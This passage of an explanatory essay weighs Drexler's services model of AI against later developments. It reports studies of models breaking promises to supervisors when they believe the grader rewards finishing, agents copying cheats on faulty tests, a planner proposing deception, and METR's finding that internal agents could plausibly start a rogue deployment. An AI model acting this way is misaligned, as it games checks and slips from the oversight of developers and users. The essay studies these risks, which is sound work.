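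Now try to describe the pair with one utility function $U$. Since it never moves between the plane and the slow train in either direction, $U(\text{plane}) = U(\text{slow})$. For the same reason, $U(\text{plane}) = U(\text{express})$. So the two trains must have equal utility. Yet the pair always prefers the express, which requires $U(\text{express}) > U(\text{slow})$. No function can satisfy all of this. (A function that gives every plan the same number is technically compatible with any behaviour, but it predicts nothing.)

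The example proves only that a group *need not* act as a single maximiser. If a manager tells the services to count each hour as $2, they can add up one total for each plan: $90 for the slow train, $81 for the express and $70 for the plane. The pair then has a single goal and picks the plane. Drexler noted that services with fixed behaviour can't negotiate such a deal among themselves, but their owner can impose one, and has good reason to if they want consistent decisions.

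A group of services can also do harm without maximising anything. If a truck is cheaper and faster because its driver hasn't slept, both services will approve it, since neither measures the driver's safety. Services that check one another protect only what at least one of them measures.

Drexler wrote that combinations of services could implement anything up to a full AGI agent, and that evolution had already produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems. He did not claim that the theorem's limits made services safe, and he warned people to watch for coupled services developing unintended, agentlike behaviour. He called for further study of how to avoid it. He thought engineers should study how to build stable and transparent systems, while others used theories of agents to work out which designs might go wrong. His reassurance was mostly that strange interactions between services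 would probably become routine early enough to give researchers plenty of practice with small failures.

Ngo saw the coordination of services as a likely source of trouble. An AI overseer that could combine services for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. It might also need very long training episodes to be able to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it ended up with goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, so the question is again whether that design could compete.

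Dai found a similar problem in a much simpler system, in which one service makes plans and another carries them out. The planner is bounded, since it stops after a limited time. But Dai saw nothing in the time limit to prevent it from answering a request to cure cancer with a plan that involves deceiving people who might interfere, or even human extinction. A person could read the plan and reject it, but somebody in a hurry might drop the human-readable version and have the planner write directly for the service that carries out the plan.

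Shah had thought such a pair would not pursue dangerous subgoals, but he conceded that he had been wrong. The subgoals would now be in the plan, "one level up" from the service that wrote it. He still expected this to be easier to deal with, because people can inspect a plan or run it past a separate model of human approval, while an AGI agent would hide its plans and resist any change to its goal. That advantage depends on people using these checks, and in Dai's scenario someone removes them to save time.

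McCluskey thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software. For medical research, Drexler pictured separate systems for designing experiments, modelling biology, managing projects and reviewing proposals, with doctors, regulators and patients overseeing the work. On rereading the report, McCluskey decided that senior officials would also have planning services powerful enough to be dangerous, and would probably restrict access to them.

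Splitting up the cancer project makes each part safer, but someone still has to divide the problem sensibly and combine the results. Ngo expected an overseer to do this work. He summed up his objections as a dilemma, roughly that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

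## How the services model compares with AI since 2020

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. These models learn to predict text and can then follow written instructions on almost any subject. By 2023, people were using a single model to translate, write code and answer medical questions. That year Drexler reviewed his report section by section and thought its abstract picture still fitted quite well, although the technology had turned out unlike anything he had anticipated.

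Several of Drexler's expectations had held up. Developers were using language models to write training data for other models and to give feedback on their answers, so AI was contributing to AI research without any system modifying itself. The models had also learned a lot about the world without pursuing goals in it. They could predict what people would approve of, and Drexler pointed out that a program could use such predictions to determine that maximising paperclips isn't an acceptable goal.

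Drexler had expected separate systems to provide separate services, but one general technology came to provide many of them. He argued that this still fit his model, because a general system is easy to adapt to a narrow job. But he conceded that it significantly weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complicated than a set of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. Language models can play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world, which Drexler called "far from reassuring". He still presented the services model as an addition to the work on dangerous agents.

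One reader's example shows why developers stopped training a new system for every job. Suppose automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while training one general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion by the first method and about $1.1 trillion by the second. Once somebody has paid for the general model, automation can spread very quickly. Few firms can afford to train one, so most services will be built on a handful of models and may share their flaws.

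### Open agencies

By then Drexler had also proposed the *open agency model*, which separates roles without specifying which systems fill them. To build a factory, for example, some models would draft competing plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and agents would carry it out in pieces, each with a budget and a deadline. One very capable model could in principle fill every role except the human one. Engineers no longer have to split up the system's knowledge, only its authority, so Drexler can accept much of what Shah had said about end-to-end training.

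One of several objections from readers was that people get little control by choosing among plans. Picking one plan out of $N$ conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even choosing from four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a single plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. The reader suggested having people compare two drafts at a time and give feedback, so that information about their preferences accumulates. The calculation shows that people can't specify a plan by selecting it, but they don't need to if the models can already predict most of what they want, and a veto takes only one bit. Selection still fails when every plan on offer has the same hidden flaw.

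Another reader thought an open agency would be too slow in a conflict, because a single system that tracks the whole military situation and makes its own decisions can respond before a rival's planners, critics and officials have finished their work. Gwern had described the same bottleneck. Drexler had accepted single agents for fast, narrow tasks such as driving, but war requires fast decisions across a wide range of tasks.

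The objection about money is harder for Drexler to answer. He had claimed that AGI agents offer no compelling value because services can do every useful job. A reader replied that this may be true for the productive economy, but not for a person who only wants more money. Such a person has no particular jobs to order, and would pay for an agent that finds its own opportunities and keeps going with hardly any supervision, which is the open-endedness Drexler hoped to remove. The owner could limit the agent to $500 and one month, but each limit reduces the expected profit, and an owner with competitors will be tempted to let the agent renew automatically each month.

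Also in 2023, Ben West asked on the online forum LessWrong who had been right about tools and agents. One answer credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems that produce text for people to use, but judged that Gwern was winning because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Another person expected that a robot running on a language model would fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room, unlike the literal-minded maximisers in older warnings. Both judgments were made early, when the systems still mostly answered questions in a chat window.

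### Generality as a job

Drexler has kept revising the services model in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he admitted that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. He now treats the general language model as a specialist in coordinating the other specialists. He cited Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

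His economic argument starts from the cost of training. Training a model takes computing power roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. Larger models need proportionally more text, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models a tenth as large, or 10,000 models a hundredth as large.

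That calculation covers only computing. Drexler acknowledged that specialist models also need carefully chosen data and expert evaluation, and that companies had found it easier to spend money on one big model. He expected AI assistance to lower these other costs. He also warned that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources even with few abilities of its own. Ngo had feared something similar from an overseer.

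*The Resource Frame* (2026) discusses the motives of AI systems. It revises Drexler's November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, whose title he later said left out important qualifiers. Drexler again contrasts evolution with engineering, and adds that a model's survival isn't part of its score in training. He therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He accepts that more dangerous agency can arise from particular causes, such as imitation of the people in the training text, some kinds of reinforcement learning, or companies that set AI to maximise profit.

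He also argued that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some design avoids this. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks safe superhuman AI is impossible. It doesn't help much in predicting what people will build, and one badly designed agent might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Drexler thinks recent developments in AI support his model. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, he wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and that "agentic" software mostly organises work on particular tasks. This claim is about what developers build, so it can be compared with the evidence, as can several claims from 2019.

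### Faster AI research

AI now does part of the work of AI research, as Drexler forecast. He wrote in *The Resource Frame* that AI systems increasingly help design network architectures, tune training settings and evaluate other models. He cited NovelSeek in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. NovelSeek is a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in which several agents develop training methods and architectures for particular scientific tasks.

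These examples of recursive technology improvement support Drexler's view that such improvement doesn't require one system that repeatedly rewrites itself. They are weaker evidence for services over agents, because Shah and Ngo also expected powerful services to come first, and much of the help comes from general language models rather than specialized systems.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It found that Anthropic's argument in the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. It also concluded that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

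Drexler hoped that people could stay outside the inner loop of research and watch for danger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives some reason to doubt that this is working. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR was assessing what the agents could do, and a plausible ability to start a small rogue deployment is far short of a takeover. But the research services in CAIS were supposed to perform bounded tasks and have no such motive.

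### Agents at work

People now widely use agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and act with little human direction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes them as ubiquitous in modern work. This is strong evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that people would see little reason to let software take the last step for them.

Demand for agents that do particular jobs counts less against Drexler, because CAIS has always included agents that do bounded tasks, such as renewing a user's car insurance policy by Friday for under $600. Drexler thought an AGI agent was unnecessary, and demand for these narrower agents doesn't show that anyone wants an AGI agent.

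The boundary Drexler drew between services and AGI agents has moved. The translation networks he described in 2019 could not send an email, whatever their users asked for. A general agent already has most of the abilities that an open-ended task requires, and it is limited by its training to refuse some requests, its permissions, and what the user types. A customer who wants more money in the bank can remove the limit on the task with one sentence, so people may no longer be able to tell from the product whether it is a service or something much closer to an AGI agent.

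### Seeking reward

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a system does, and the training program uses that score, called the reward, to adjust the system's parameters. In section 18 of the report, Drexler argued that this doesn't make the system an agent that seeks reward, because the reward is part of the training process and isn't something the trained system receives. In 2026, he similarly argued that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

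This is difficult to test by watching a system work, because a system that follows the developers and one that follows the grader will do the same thing if the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because a capable model given these claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

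Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If beliefs about the grader made no difference, the two copies should have broken the promise about equally often. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
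|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version followed the grader far more closely. In a more mundane test, the documents described preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. The effect changed comparatively little when neither party to the conflict was a grader, so the training had made the model especially sensitive to graders, not just more obedient in general. Højmark and colleagues also found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

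The comparison between versions is imperfect. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. The models also lacked the safety training that a released product would get. The researchers define reward-seeking by how much a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour, so a model can meet the definition during a single task without planning to collect rewards over the long term.

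Drexler's point about definitions still holds, since reinforcement learning needn't produce a system whose goals involve its grader. But as a prediction about training in practice, the claim now looks wrong for at least some models. The result also shows a gap in his argument that strong optimization removes whatever a task doesn't need. Predicting what the grader will reward is useful whenever the grader's judgment decides the score, so optimization will tend to preserve that skill.

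Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make the problem worse, because following the grader is one strategy that earns high scores in many different environments. Their experiments didn't compare narrow systems with general ones. But if their reasoning is right, training a system only to translate would probably encourage this strategy less than training an assistant on thousands of different jobs. That is a good argument for the narrow services Drexler recommended, but developers have mostly built general systems.

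### Many copies of one model

CAIS also relies on diverse critics that check other systems' work. In Section 20 of the report, Drexler argued that people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust individually, as long as those systems can't collude. He reprinted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, and can watch each other's repeated decisions, and when the scheme can survive a defector.

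The value of having several critics depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, it is still 50%. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how teams of agents behave when one of them cheats. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but it was told not to write code just to pass the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by writing such code. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted,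 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably prevent agents from using it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

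These agents lacked the diversity that Drexler requires. In the networks, and in the main comparisons of labels and warnings, every agent ran on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents could also see each other's work over several rounds, so the design had several of the features that Drexler says make collusion easier. Their behavior wasn't really collusion, though, because they copied a method that worked, often citing its acceptance as the reason, and didn't have to agree on a plan. The experiments therefore don't refute section 20, but they identify a danger it says little about, which is that systems can fail together just by learning from one another.

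Some of the results favour Drexler's remedies. The reviewer caught almost every cheat, so giving a separate system the job of criticism worked well for detecting them. Limiting what agents pass on also seems to help. Vaid gave some agents a second problem and a fresh record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline.

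Dissent also helped, up to a point. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, which suggests that an automated check that approves bad work can outweigh a critic who objects to it.

A team of different models might do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so adding it to a team of more easily influenced models might expose faults that the others would not report. Testing this would require comparing mixed and uniform teams on the same problems. The best choice of model may also depend on the task, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.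 Most services are now built on a few general models, so reviewers bought from ten different suppliers could still all run on the same one.
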